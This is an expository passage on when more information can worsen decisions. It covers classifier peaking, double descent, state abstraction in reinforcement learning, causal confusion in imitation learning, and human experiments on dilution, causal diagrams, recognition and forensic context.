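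*On the Peaking of the Hughes Mean Recognition Accuracy* (Van Campenhout, 1978) resolved the paradox by showing that Hughes had compared statistical models that are not comparable. With two cells, Hughes' assumption makes a 90:10 split of a class's probability as likely as a 50:50 split. But if 1,000 cells are merged into two halves, his assumption for 1,000 cells implies that each half almost always has between 45% and 55% of each class's probability, so knowing which half a measurement falls in helps very little in identifying the class. Increasing the number of cells therefore changed the classification problems to ones where the coarse measurement was nearly useless, rather than measuring the same problems more finely.

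Duin proved that a classifier's average error cannot rise when it gains new features (inputs such as a single measurement), provided it keeps its old ones and uses the best rule for the problems it actually faces. That rule can always give a new feature zero weight, which is Savage's freedom to ignore. A worse rule has no such guarantee. When features are independent, yes-or-no, and have probabilities equally likely to take any value, classifiers that use raw frequencies show peaking, meaning that accuracy rises and then falls as features are added, while those that use Bayesian estimates do not. *Hughes phenomenon*, an article on the pattern-recognition website 37steps, adds that practitioners have seen peaking many times, so the effect is real even though Hughes' explanation fails.

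### Trunk's example

In *A Problem of Dimensionality*, Trunk (1979) kept the problem fixed and only added features. The problem has two equally common classes. Feature i has a normal distribution with variance 1, and its mean is 1/√i in one class and −1/√i in the other. The features are independent, and each helps to tell the classes apart, though later ones help less.

When the means are known, the best classifier multiplies each feature by its mean in the positive class, adds the products and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. With d features, let H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d. For a case from the positive class, the sum has mean and variance both equal to H, so the probability of error is Φ(−√H), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. H grows without limit as d increases, so the probability of error falls towards zero.

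A classifier that doesn't know the means can estimate them from n training examples, by reversing the signs of those from the negative class and averaging. Each estimate then equals the true mean mᵢ plus an error eᵢ with variance 1/n. For a new case from the positive class, feature i equals mᵢ plus noise wᵢ with variance 1. The classifier's total is the sum of (mᵢ + wᵢ)(mᵢ + eᵢ), which multiplies out into four parts:

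- the sum of mᵢ², which is H
- the sum of mᵢwᵢ, with mean 0 and variance H
- the sum of mᵢeᵢ, with mean 0 and variance H/n
- the sum of wᵢeᵢ, with mean 0 and variance d/n

The parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If we treat the total as normal, which is reasonable for a sum of many independent terms, the probability of error is approximately

Φ(−H / √(H(1 + 1/n) + d/n))

The error eventually rises because of the last term, d/n. Feature i adds only 1/i to H, but it adds 1/n to the variance however weak it is. H grows about as fast as the logarithm of d, while the square root eventually grows like √(d/n). Their ratio therefore goes to zero, and the error goes to one half, the same as a coin toss, even though the added features are useful.

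| Features | Means known | Means estimated from 10 examples | Means estimated from 100 examples | 10 examples, weak features scaled down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4% | 7.7% | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| 23 | 2.7% | 7.0% | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 9.5% | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 37.9% | 17.5% | 4.9% |

The approximation slightly overstates the error when there are few features. With ten features and ten examples, the exact figure is about 7%. The best number of features according to the formula is 23 with ten examples and about 155 with a hundred.

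In the last column, the learner has the same ten examples but expects later features to be weaker. It multiplies its estimate for feature i by n/(n + i), which is the Bayesian estimate if the learner's prior for that mean is normal with variance 1/i. This halves the estimate for the tenth feature and cuts the estimate for the thousandth to about a hundredth. The rise disappears, and the learner does better with 1,000 features than with 23. So the learner in the third column needs a better idea of how much to trust each estimate, not less information. Dropping features is a crude substitute for knowing how much to trust them.

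37steps' *Trunk's example* also finds that peaking disappears if the learner scales down the weaker features, but notes that in practice people seldom know how the features rank. If features are added in random order, the average error starts high and falls to the same final level as before, with neither a peak nor an early stretch of low error. Ranking features by how well each performs alone on the training data gives good results much sooner, again without a systematic peak. Peaking may therefore be much weaker in practice than in Trunk's example, but no classifier avoids it completely, because a weak feature can look good by chance in a single dataset.

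Useless inputs can harm a classifier trained on real data. *Rapid, Machine-Learned Resource Allocation* (2011) describes a classifier that helps astronomers decide which gamma-ray bursts to spend telescope time on. It is a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees and has a reputation for coping well with useless inputs. When the researchers added columns of random numbers to the classifier's features, even a few noticeably lowered its performance.

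### When adding still more features helps

Many modern models have far more adjustable parameters than training examples and still predict well. In some of them, prediction error rises as the number of features approaches the number of examples, peaks there, and falls again as more features are added, a pattern called *double descent*. The name became popular in 2019, but *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the pattern to experiments by Vallet and others in 1989, and credits Duin with first showing similar curves on real data in 2000.

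Linear regression shows why the peak occurs. A model with fewer weights than examples cannot fit every example exactly, so it averages out some of the noise. When the model has as many weights as examples, exactly one set of weights fits all the examples and their noise, and those weights may have to be very large. With more weights than examples, many sets fit exactly, and the usual procedure picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Extra features let the model fit the noise with smaller weights.

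*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) derives the exact error for a simple case. The outcome is a weighted sum of D independent features plus noise, and the learner fits a model to n examples using only p of the features. The table applies the paper's formulas to 100 features and 40 examples. The squared weights add up to 1, with the jth largest proportional to 1/j², and the noise has variance 0.04.

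| Features used | Squared error, features in random order | Squared error, strongest features first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 14 | 1.40 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 3.21 | 0.23 |
| 38 | 25.7 | 1.94 |
| 50 | 3.04 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If nobody knows which features matter, using all 100 is best, and keeping a random half would make the error more than four times as large. But someone who could pick the 14 strongest would cut the error from 0.67 to 0.12. Double descent is therefore an argument against blind filtering, but informed filtering can still help. Belkin and colleagues also show that with features in random order, the full set is best only if the signal is strong enough compared with the noise. With these numbers, the squared weights must add up to at least 1.7 times the noise variance. Below that, the learner does best using no features.

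More examples can increase the error in the same way as more features. If the learner uses all 100 features, the formulas give an error of 0.41 with 80 examples, 3.98 with 98 and 0.08 with 200. A learner with 98 examples would do better if it used only 80 of them.

With a better way of fitting its model, the learner would not have to make this choice. Belkin and colleagues cite a proof by Hastie and others that the peak vanishes if the learner penalizes large weights by the optimal amount. Loog and colleagues note that support vector machines, another type of classifier, showed no such peak in Duin's experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading double descent as a general law that larger models predict better, since the exact results concern a particular linear model and one way of fitting it.

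### Coarser states for sequential decisions

The same trade-off arises when an agent makes a series of decisions. Suppose an operator decides each day whether to service a machine or run it. The state is the number of days since the last service, from 0 to 99. Each action earns a reward and leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. This is a *Markov decision process*. A reward received one day later is worth γ times as much, where γ is the discount factor.

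If she has few records, she may group the days into ten bands of ten and learn one rule for each band. This is a *state abstraction*, which simplifies a problem by treating different situations as the same. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought the many earlier rules for merging states into one framework. She loses nothing by merging days 41 and 42 if every action has the same long-run value on both, but merged states are usually only similar.

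Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that estimates rewards and transitions from a fixed set of records, using a given abstraction, and then plans as if the estimates were exact. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ)² × (approximation error + estimation error)

The approximation error measures how much the merged states differ in their rewards and in where their actions lead. More records do not reduce it. The estimation error is

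R/(1 − γ) × √(ln(2KA/δ) / 2m)

where R is the largest possible reward, K the number of abstract states, A the number of actions, and m the smallest number of records for any pair of abstract state and action. Merging states lowers K and raises m.

Suppose the operator has 2,000 records spread evenly over days and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. Using bands instead of separate days raises the number of records for each pair from 10 to 100 and cuts the estimation error from 6.7 to 1.8. Judged by the bound, bands are better unless they add more than 4.9 to the approximation error. With a hundred times as many records, the estimation errors fall to 0.67 for separate days and 0.18 for bands, so bands are better only if they add less than about 0.5.

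These figures show little more than the direction of the trade-off. Multiplying 6.7 by 2/(1 − γ)² gives a bound of more than 1,000 on a loss that cannot exceed 10, so the true changeover may come much earlier or later.

The operator also doesn't know the approximation errors. Jiang and colleagues give her a test for choosing between the two versions. She first solves the problem with bands to get a value for each action in each band. Then she uses the daily records to look one step ahead from each separate day, and compares the results with the band values. If the largest disagreement is more than about twice the estimation error for separate days, she switches to separate days. Otherwise the disagreement could easily be chance, and she keeps the bands. Jiang and colleagues prove that the resulting bound on her loss is at most the bound for the better version multiplied by a factor proportional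 to 1/(1 − γ). The test restores much of the ability to ignore information, because an agent can receive the finer states and use the records to decide whether they help.

An agent often has to infer the state from past observations because it can't observe the state directly. François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017) ask how much of its history such an agent should use in *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*. They also split the loss into a part that remains with unlimited data and a part due to limited data. Forgetting observations can increase the first part, while the bound on the second grows with the number of histories the agent distinguishes.

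Researchers tested how much history an agent should use in 50 randomly generated environments, each with five hidden states, two actions and five possible observations. In each state, the most informative observation appears half the time. An agent that uses only the latest observation distinguishes 5 situations. One that also uses the previous observation and action distinguishes 50, and one that goes back a further step distinguishes 500. The agents learned from between 2 and 5,000 recorded runs of 100 steps each. With few runs, agents using the shortest history earned the most reward. As the number of runs grew, using two observations became best, then three.

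Long histories hurt neural networks less than they hurt agents that only counted outcomes, probably because a network can treat similar histories alike without being programmed to. When data were scarce, though, the networks still did worse with long histories than with short ones. Planning less far ahead also helped when data were scarce but hurt when they were plentiful.

Since the theoretical bounds are loose, François-Lavet and colleagues recommend choosing the amount of history by *validation*, which means setting aside part of the data and seeing which version does best on it. Validation also works for Trunk's classifier and for the trainee with too many shades. It relies on future data resembling the data set aside, which may not hold for an agent whose actions can change what it sees next.

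### The brake light

In *imitation learning*, a system learns a task from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, *behavioural cloning*, trains a model to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw, then has the model take the actions it predicts. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how extra information can make this method fail.

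In their example, two models learn to drive from the same video, but one model's copy has the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts a while, so in the recordings the light is a reliable sign that the driver is braking, and the model trained on the unmasked video learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the model brakes, so it can't prompt the model to start braking. The model trained on the masked video has to learn when to brake from pedestrians and other cars, and it drives well.

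De Haan and colleagues call the lamp a *nuisance variable*, an input that correlates with the right action in the training data but does not cause it. They call the resulting failure causal misidentification, though *causal confusion*, from their title, is more common.

They tested the idea on three Atari games and two standard control tasks, one with a car that must climb out of a valley and one with a hopping robot. Some models received the expert's previous action as part of their input, which in the games was a small number drawn on the screen. The other models received random noise in its place in the control tasks and the ordinary picture in the games. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. All the models predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations they had not trained on. The models without the previous action approached the expert's scores as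 the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the models that saw the previous action predicted the expert better but played worse.

The researchers had added those nuisance variables themselves. For a more natural case, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Wang and others, who trained models to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Some models also received the car's recent path as input.

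| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Collisions varied widely between runs, with a spread of 5.72 around the average with history and 2.55 without, so the collision counts alone are weak evidence. But the difference is in the same direction on all three measures of driving. The Hughes effect cannot explain the result, because a model that had estimated too much from too little data would have done worse on the held-out data, and the models with history did better.

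### Why more recordings may not help

Suppose the expert brakes in half of all video frames and switches between braking and not braking once every hundred frames on average. The lamp shows what she did in the previous frame, so it matches her current action 99% of the time. The model's detector for hazards in the picture matches her action only 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of the lamp's. When the two disagree, the odds are 99 to 19 in favour of the lamp. The model therefore predicts the expert best by copying the lamp and ignoring the detector.

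On held-out recordings this rule is right 99% of the time. On the road, the lamp shows what the model did in the previous frame, so a model that starts without braking never brakes and is wrong in half of all frames. A model that could not see the lamp would use the detector and be right 95% of the time.

More recordings would only improve the model's estimates of the 99% and the 95%, and make it more confident in the wrong rule. The model fits the recordings correctly but wrongly treats the lamp as meaning the same thing when the model is driving. The assumption that the agent knows the probability model therefore fails. De Haan and colleagues explain this in terms of causal inference. The model learns how likely the expert is to brake when the lamp *happens* to be on, but it needs to learn how likely she would be to brake if someone *switched* the lamp on.

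More recordings can help if the true cause is fully visible. With a perfect detector, hazards would predict the expert's actions better than the lamp does in the few frames where she starts or stops braking. Given enough of those frames, the model could learn the right rule, which may be why some models in the experiments caught up after many more demonstrations.

Some researchers reject the causal explanation. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, mention work that attributes such failures to *covariate shift*, in which a learner's small errors lead it into situations the expert never met. Both explanations fit the lamp example, since a driver who fails to brake soon reaches situations missing from the recordings. On either account, the learner lacks evidence about what to do in situations its own behaviour creates.

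### Finding out what to hide

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to learn by experiment which inputs to hide. They train one network to act with any subset of its inputs by masking a random subset at each training step. Since n inputs have 2^n subsets, too many to try one by one, they test only some and estimate from the results how much each input helps or hurts.

The method can test subsets of inputs in two ways. It can let the network act with a given subset and record the total reward, or collect situations in which different subsets lead to different actions and ask the expert what she would do. Letting the network act worked better overall. On the two control tasks, this approach found the right inputs and closed most of the gap within tens of attempts. It also greatly improved the scores in all three Atari games, where asking the expert did not work. In Pong, it kept the inputs describing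 the ball and paddles and discarded those describing the number on the screen.

DAgger, an older method, repeatedly queries the expert about what to do in situations the learner's own actions lead to. It hides no inputs, but it needed hundreds of answers on the car task and tens of thousands on the hopping task to match the new method, which used far fewer. Hiding inputs at random during training, without identifying which ones matter, helped less.

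The method needs inputs that each describe one thing, because it can filter out a misleading input only if that input is separate from the useful ones. When the researchers mixed the inputs of the car task so that every number contained some information about the previous action, the score fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert answers.

The filter helps, but its designer has to know something the recordings do not contain. De Haan and colleagues get that knowledge from rewards or by asking the expert more questions. In the brake-light example, it comes from a person who knows how cars work.

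### Current robots

Causal confusion remains a problem in robots built on much larger models, and Guo and colleagues review a range of cases. Driving systems given their own speed learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and those given their history learn to repeat their last action. Robot arms attend to irrelevant objects in the demonstrations. Some general-purpose robot models tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint, and many models that take both pictures and written instructions hardly react when the wording changes. Guo and colleagues find that each case has needed either its own fix or the laborious process of repeatedly asking an expert, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

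In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) let the person who demonstrates a task show the robot what matters. A robot arm taught to pick up a coffee cup that always stands beside a bowl may learn to reach for the place next to the bowl, and fail when the bowl is gone. To prevent this, the teacher puts markers on the relevant objects and describes the task in words. The system uses these hints to train a filter that extracts the relevant features from the camera images. After training, the robot needs neither markers nor descriptions. It did better than robots trained with several other methods, especially in new situations, and teachers spent less total time because they gave fewer demonstrations.

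Dai and colleagues also state that the number of demonstrations a linear model needs grows exponentially with the number of features. That seems too pessimistic. Under Belkin and colleagues' formula, estimation error stays about the same if the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of features.

Guo and colleagues themselves study a small module that corrects a large robot model. A human operator watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. The module learns from the difference between the operator's action and the one the large model had intended, and its output is added to the large model's action from then on. Guo and colleagues prove that telling the module what the large model intends to do defeats the purpose, even though doing so seems natural. The module can then subtract the intended action and substitute its own. Its task becomes the same as learning the operator's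 whole behaviour from scratch, which a small module with a few corrections to learn from cannot do.

Their solution is to hide the intended action from the module. In simulation, success rates rose by 19 to 36 percentage points over the uncorrected models. On a real task, plugging a connector into a socket, the success rate rose from 10% to 53.3% after two hours of human corrections. These gains come from the whole method, so they do not measure the effect of hiding the intended action alone.

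Enough data would make the shortcut harmless, although, as Guo and colleagues write, no amount would remove it. A module that had learned the operator's behaviour perfectly could safely replace the large model's action with its own. The large model computes its intended action from the same camera images that the module sees, so hiding that action works only because the module is too small to recompute it. There would be less reason to hide it if the module were bigger and had more corrections to learn from.

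## Experiments with people

To test fairly whether information itself makes people decide worse, an experiment must compare the full information with a true garbling of it. Many well-known "less is more" experiments don't do this. Often the shorter version is also in a more convenient form, or whoever shortened it already knew the right answer.

### One source or two

Guan (2024), in *Experimental Studies on Information Economics*, kept the information fixed and changed only whether people had to combine it. A hundred subjects in a university laboratory saw ten triangles and ten circles. A computer selected one of the twenty, and a subject could earn $12 by correctly guessing its shape. Before guessing, she received information from one or more sources, each of which divided the objects into groups and revealed which group contained the selected object.

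In one of Guan's examples, the first source has a group of 8 triangles and 2 circles and a group of 2 triangles and 8 circles. The second source has a group of 5 triangles and 8 circles and a group of 5 triangles and 2 circles. A subject with both sources learns one group from each and has to work out which objects the two groups share. In the alternative version, Guan had already combined the sources into a single source with four groups, one for each overlap.

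| Group from first source | Group from second source | Objects in both | Best guess | Guess from adding the groups up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 triangles, 2 circles | 5 triangles, 8 circles | 5 triangles | Triangle | Triangle (13 to 10) |
| 8 triangles, 2 circles | 5 triangles, 2 circles | 3 triangles, 2 circles | Triangle | Triangle (13 to 4) |
| 2 triangles, 8 circles | 5 triangles, 2 circles | 2 triangles | Triangle | Circle (7 to 10) |
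| 2 triangles, 8 circles | 5 triangles, 8 circles | 8 circles | Circle | Circle (7 to 16) |

Across all the examples, subjects made the best possible guess 98% of the time with the combined source and 85% of the time with two separate ones. With the combined source, 76 of them never made a mistake, compared with 32 when the sources were separate. About 82% of the mistakes fit the rule in the last column, which adds up the triangles and circles in both groups and picks the more common shape.

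The combined and separate sources give the same information, since anyone who knows both groups can work out the overlap. The gap of 13 points therefore measures the difficulty of combining information, not the effect of having it. Everyone saw the combined sources first, so practice should have favoured the separate ones, though tiredness may have favoured the combined ones.

In this example, someone who follows the adding-up rule guesses right for 16 of the 20 objects, the same number as with the first source alone, which means the second source doesn't harm her either. The best guesses are right for 18, so she misses the benefit of the second source.

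Subjects did much worse when they had to choose which sources to receive. Guan offered them two pairs of sources, and the better pair always allowed guesses that were 10 percentage points more accurate. Subjects picked the better pair 56% of the time. When he showed each pair as a single combined source, they picked the better one 77% of the time. The two pairs always shared one source, and most people seem to have ignored it and compared the other two as if each would be used alone. When the better pair contained the source that was less useful alone, people chose that pair only 45% of the time. Even the 32 subjects who guessed perfectly tended to compare the pairs this way.

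People can combine sources when the task is simple enough. In *The Value of and Demand for Diverse News Sources*, Calford and Chakraborty (2022) gave subjects signals with an obvious bias, and 63% of the subjects corrected for it properly.

### Disliking detail

Guan, Ryan Oprea and Sevgi Yuksel used a similar game to test whether people want detail that cannot improve their guesses. A computer drew one of ten balls, six blue and four red. The 163 subjects ranked sixteen sources of information and stated how much they would pay for each.

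One source divided ten balls into a group of five blue balls and a group of one blue and four red balls. A finer source also split the second group into a pair with one ball of each colour and a group of three red balls. The coarser source is a garbling of the finer one, and with either source the best guesses of colour are right for nine balls out of ten. An ideal agent would therefore be indifferent between them, but 77% of subjects ranked the coarser source higher.

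Subjects lose no money by preferring the simpler of two equally useful sources. But the experiment also included a source that allowed fewer correct guesses than either. Only 19% of subjects ranked it above the coarser source, while 60% ranked it above the finer one. The finer source would have earned them more money, but its useless detail put them off.

This experiment compares true garblings, but subjects had trouble choosing a source, not using it. Given any of the sixteen sources, they guessed as well as possible 98% of the time, so they could easily ignore the extra split once they had it. The aversion to useless detail persisted among subjects who had already made all their guesses and could see them on the screen. Guan and his co-authors attribute it to the effort of working out what a detailed source is worth. About two thirds of the subjects disliked useless detail, while a quarter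 tended to prefer it.

### Causal diagrams

Everyday decisions add a complication, because people already have beliefs about the subject. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked 1,718 people online how a new college student could avoid putting on weight. The options were a 30-minute walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding friends and watching less television. The researchers counted diet as correct because it acts most directly on weight. Some people saw only the question. Others also read a short text about what affects body weight, or saw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

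| Question | No extra information | Text | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 88.8% | 82.7% | 80.1% |
| Body weight, new sample | 89.1% | 81.3% | 77.4% |
| Diabetes, people without the condition | 69.9% | – | 86.6% |
| Diabetes, new sample without the condition | 66.9% | – | 86.6% |

The question alone is a garbling of the question with a diagram, so Good's theorem rules out a loss like the one on body weight for an ideal agent. Accuracy also fell on a question about retirement savings, from 70.3% to 58.0%. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in *Causal information changes how we reason*, which tested 337 people on four questions about health and money. Participants were right 61.6% of the time with no extra information, 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram.

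Zheng and colleagues suspected that people struggle to combine new information with what they already believe. Their subjects could read the diagrams, since about 80% answered correctly when the topic was invented, such as alien mind control. The diabetes result also fits this explanation, because most people without the condition have few beliefs about managing it. The direct test, on people with type 2 diabetes, was too small to be conclusive. Accuracy was 61.5% among the 13 people who didn't see the diagram and 50.0% among the 10 who did.

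Kleinberg and colleagues asked people to explain their answers in writing. When the information was a diagram, people who said they relied entirely on it tended to do better. When it was text, people who said it only partly matched their beliefs tended to do worse. These are correlations, and people who say they rely on a diagram may differ from the rest in other ways.

The scoring in both studies has a weakness because the researchers decided which answer was correct. A person who switches answers after reading about several causes of weight gain has not necessarily become worse at giving advice. In the first experiment, the share of participants recommending the weekend walk rose from 9.1% to 14.5% with either kind of information.

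### Who chose what to leave out

In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) then tested whether a shorter diagram would help. For each of twelve topics, such as buying a house or giving to charity, they drew a full diagram with twelve factors and a simple one with only the paths that led to the right answer. In one experiment, some people saw the simple diagram with two factors added. In another, some saw the full diagram with the relevant paths in orange.

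| Experiment | No diagram | Simple | Simple plus two factors | Full | Full with highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight, 263 people | 68.3% | 84.1% | – | 68.1% | – |
| Twelve topics, 300 people | 59.0% | 72.5% | – | 60.4% | – |
| Twelve topics, 300 people | 65.8% | – | – | 65.1% | 81.1% |
| Twelve topics, 400 people | 54.0% | 74.6% | 63.3% | 58.6% | – |

The simple diagram shows only part of the full one, but it is not a garbling of it, because the researchers chose what to keep by looking at the answer they wanted. Like the assistant that hides incompatible software versions, they used knowledge that the full diagram does not contain, and their selection passed some of it on. A reader who suspects that everything in the simple diagram matters can look for the option that mentions what it shows.

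The highlighted diagram contains everything in the plain full diagram, but it raised accuracy by 16 points over the plain version. So people gained from being shown where to look, and there is no evidence that they also needed the other information removed. The plain full diagram did no harm either, since people did about as well with it as with no diagram.

Accuracy fell by 11 points with two added factors, a more puzzling result because some of the additions counted against a wrong answer. In a question about raising money for a cat's operation, for instance, the extra path showed that public recognition encourages donors, and one wrong option was to keep donations anonymous. Kleinberg and Marsh conclude that any information beyond what a decision needs can distract people. But the additions also made the hint less clear, since the diagram no longer pointed to a single option, and the experiment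 cannot separate the two explanations.

In the last experiment, 800 people chose how much to see for each topic. They asked for the full diagram only 14% of the time. Accuracy was 80.2% with the simple diagram, 77.0% with two added factors, 69.7% with the full diagram and 64.6% with no diagram. The difference between the simple diagram and the one with two added factors was no longer statistically significant. People who were more confident about the topics were slightly less accurate, and on average people felt most confident when they had declined a diagram.

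### Irrelevant facts

In 1981 Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley reported that people make less extreme predictions about a person when the description mixes useful facts with useless ones. They called this the *dilution effect*. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* describes a general pattern in which adding weak or neutral evidence to strong evidence lowers belief in what the strong evidence supports. This would happen if people averaged the strength of their evidence when they should add it.

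A 1975 experiment by James Shanteau shows the effect in people's numerical estimates. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and another held the reverse. People watched an experimenter draw beads from one of the boxes, putting each bead back after drawing it, and estimated the chance that the beads came from the mostly white box.

| Beads drawn so far | Average estimate | Correct probability |
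|---|---|---|
| 2 white | 69.3% | 84.5% |
| 3 white, 1 red | 64.0% | 84.5% |
| 4 white, 2 red | 60.6% | 84.5% |

A white bead multiplies the odds by 7/3 and a red one divides them by 7/3, so each later pair of one white and one red bead leaves the correct answer unchanged. People's estimates still drifted towards 50%.

Every estimate in the table still favours the right box, so someone who had to name a box would have named the same one throughout. The estimates therefore don't show that the extra beads made anyone decide worse. The later pairs were also neutral only by chance. Averaged over all the pairs that could occur, extra beads help even a person who goes with the majority and guesses when there is a tie, raising her accuracy from 70% after two beads to 78.4% after four.

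Attempts to reproduce dilution have had mixed results. In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) asked 796 people to predict students' grades, either from relevant facts alone or from relevant facts plus irrelevant remarks, such as that the student calls himself cheerful. They preregistered the study and found no dilution. *The moral dilution effect* (2025) reports four studies with 2,535 people in which irrelevant details made judgments of both good and bad characters milder, more reliably for the bad ones. Moral judgments have no correct value to compare against, so these studies cannot show whether the milder judgments were worse.

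The content of the useless facts may explain some of the disagreement. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart found that such facts change how well a person seems to fit a category. A detail that makes someone seem atypical of the category weakens the prediction, and one that makes them seem typical can strengthen it. On this account, readers used the detail because they thought it was evidence, not because they failed to ignore it.

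They may have had a reason to think so. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* traces part of the effect to the ordinary expectation that people mention things because they are relevant. Someone who hears a reference praise a candidate's handwriting can sensibly infer that there was little else to praise. This inference fails in a laboratory, because the experimenter chose the detail for being useless. Subjects who reason this way are wrong about where their information comes from, as was the operator who mistook the clerk's messages for test results.

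Where dilution does occur, it can be remedied without hiding the weaker facts. *Improving judgment accuracy by sequential adjustment* studies people who price diamonds or judge the fuel economy of cars, and who make too little use of a very good cue when weak ones appear beside it. It proposes having them judge from one cue first, such as a diamond's weight in carats, and then adjust that judgment as they see the others.

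### Names and coefficients

The clearest evidence that removing information can improve people's decisions comes from a 2007 experiment by Crystal Hall, Lynn Ariss and Alexander Todorov, published as *The Illusion of Knowledge*. Participants predicted the winners of professional basketball games. Everyone saw statistics such as the teams' records and the half-time score, and half of them also saw the teams' names.

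The version without names is a true garbling, and the researchers chose what to hide without looking at who won. Yet fans who saw the names predicted less accurately. They gave the statistics too little weight, partly because they backed familiar teams against the odds. They also felt more confident. When they bet real money, they earned less but still believed the names had helped them.

Confidence does not always change this way. In Zheng and colleagues' body-weight question, the diagram lowered accuracy and also cut the share of people who felt very confident from 82.6% to 69.5%. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether extra information is doing harm.

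Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a similar loss among people who work with a statistical model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants in all estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw only the apartment's features and the predicted price. Others also saw how much each feature added to the price. Both groups saw the same predictions.

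Seeing the workings of a small model helped people work out what it would predict. But when the model's prediction was far too high for an odd apartment, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see its workings corrected it less than people who couldn't. The researchers' likely explanation is information overload. With more numbers to look at, people may not have noticed that the apartment was strange.

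The black-box display is also a garbling of the one that shows the model's workings, and nobody tailored it to particular apartments. The loss depends on the task, though. Someone who had to predict the model's output would want to see the workings, and someone checking for gross errors might want to see them only after examining the apartment closely.

### Knowing fewer cities

Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein made the best-known claim that people can do better by knowing less. In 1996 they described a *recognition heuristic* for questions such as which of two cities is larger. Someone who has heard of only one of the cities picks that one. The rule often works because large cities appear in the news more than small ones, but a person who recognises every city can never use it.

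They later gave a formula for when this matters. Take a set of cities and ask about every possible pair. Let α be how often the recognised city is the larger one, in pairs where a person recognises only one. Let β be how often she is right when she recognises both and has to use what else she knows. When she recognises neither, she guesses. Her accuracy is then

(share of pairs with one recognised) × α + (share with both) × β + (share with neither) × ½

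If α is greater than β and neither changes with the number of cities a person recognises, someone who recognises only some of the cities can beat someone who recognises them all. The table shows the result for 100 cities when α is 80%.

| Cities recognised | Accuracy if β is 60% | Accuracy if β is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 25 | 62.0% | 63.2% |
| 50 | 67.6% | 72.6% |
| 75 | 67.0% | 78.2% |
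| 100 | 60.0% | 80.0% |

With weak further knowledge, accuracy peaks when a person recognises a little over half the cities. With better knowledge, every additional city helps.

The effect is much smaller in real data. When Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested American students on the largest cities of the United States and of Germany, the median student was right 71% of the time about American cities and 73% about German ones. It is striking that the students did no worse on a country they knew far less about, but the difference is only two points. The questions were also about different cities, so the two tests differed in more than how much the students knew.

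Critics have concentrated on how often the conditions hold. Rüdiger Pohl pointed out in 2006 that recognition is useful only for some questions. Having heard of a Swiss city is a good sign that it is large, but is almost no help in judging how far it lies from Interlaken. In 2010 Thorsten Pachur found that α and β, which are assumed to stay fixed, often change in real data with the number of things a person recognises. This can shrink or remove the predicted advantage. In the same year Konstantinos Katsikopoulos allowed for faulty memory and concluded that the effect should be common but small on average, as experiments have found.

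These results don't conflict with Blackwell's theorem, because what the less knowledgeable person knows is not a garbling of what the expert knows. Larger cities come up more often in newspapers and conversation, so which names a beginner recognizes is a signal about the cities' sizes. The expert lost that signal by learning every name. If she could remember which cities she had heard of first, or look up how often each appears in the news, she would have that signal as well as her own knowledge.

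### Forensic examiners

Some forensic laboratories keep information from their experts. An examiner who compares a fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's does not need to know that the suspect has confessed. Under *context management*, a colleague reads the police file and gives the examiner only what the comparison requires. In 2015 the National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the US government, recommended that examiners rely only on information relevant to their task.

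A small 2006 experiment did much to start this movement. Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron found five fingerprint experts who had each declared a pair of prints a match some years earlier. They showed each expert's pair to that expert again during their work, but said the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly identified a man in connection with the Madrid train bombings. Three experts said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one again called them a match.

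Examiners sometimes change their minds without such prompting. When Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave examiners the same prints again after about seven months, they changed roughly one in ten of their firm decisions. If that rate applied to Dror's experts, the chance of four or more changes out of five would be about one in 2,000. So context very probably mattered, but five people are too few to show how much it matters in ordinary casework.

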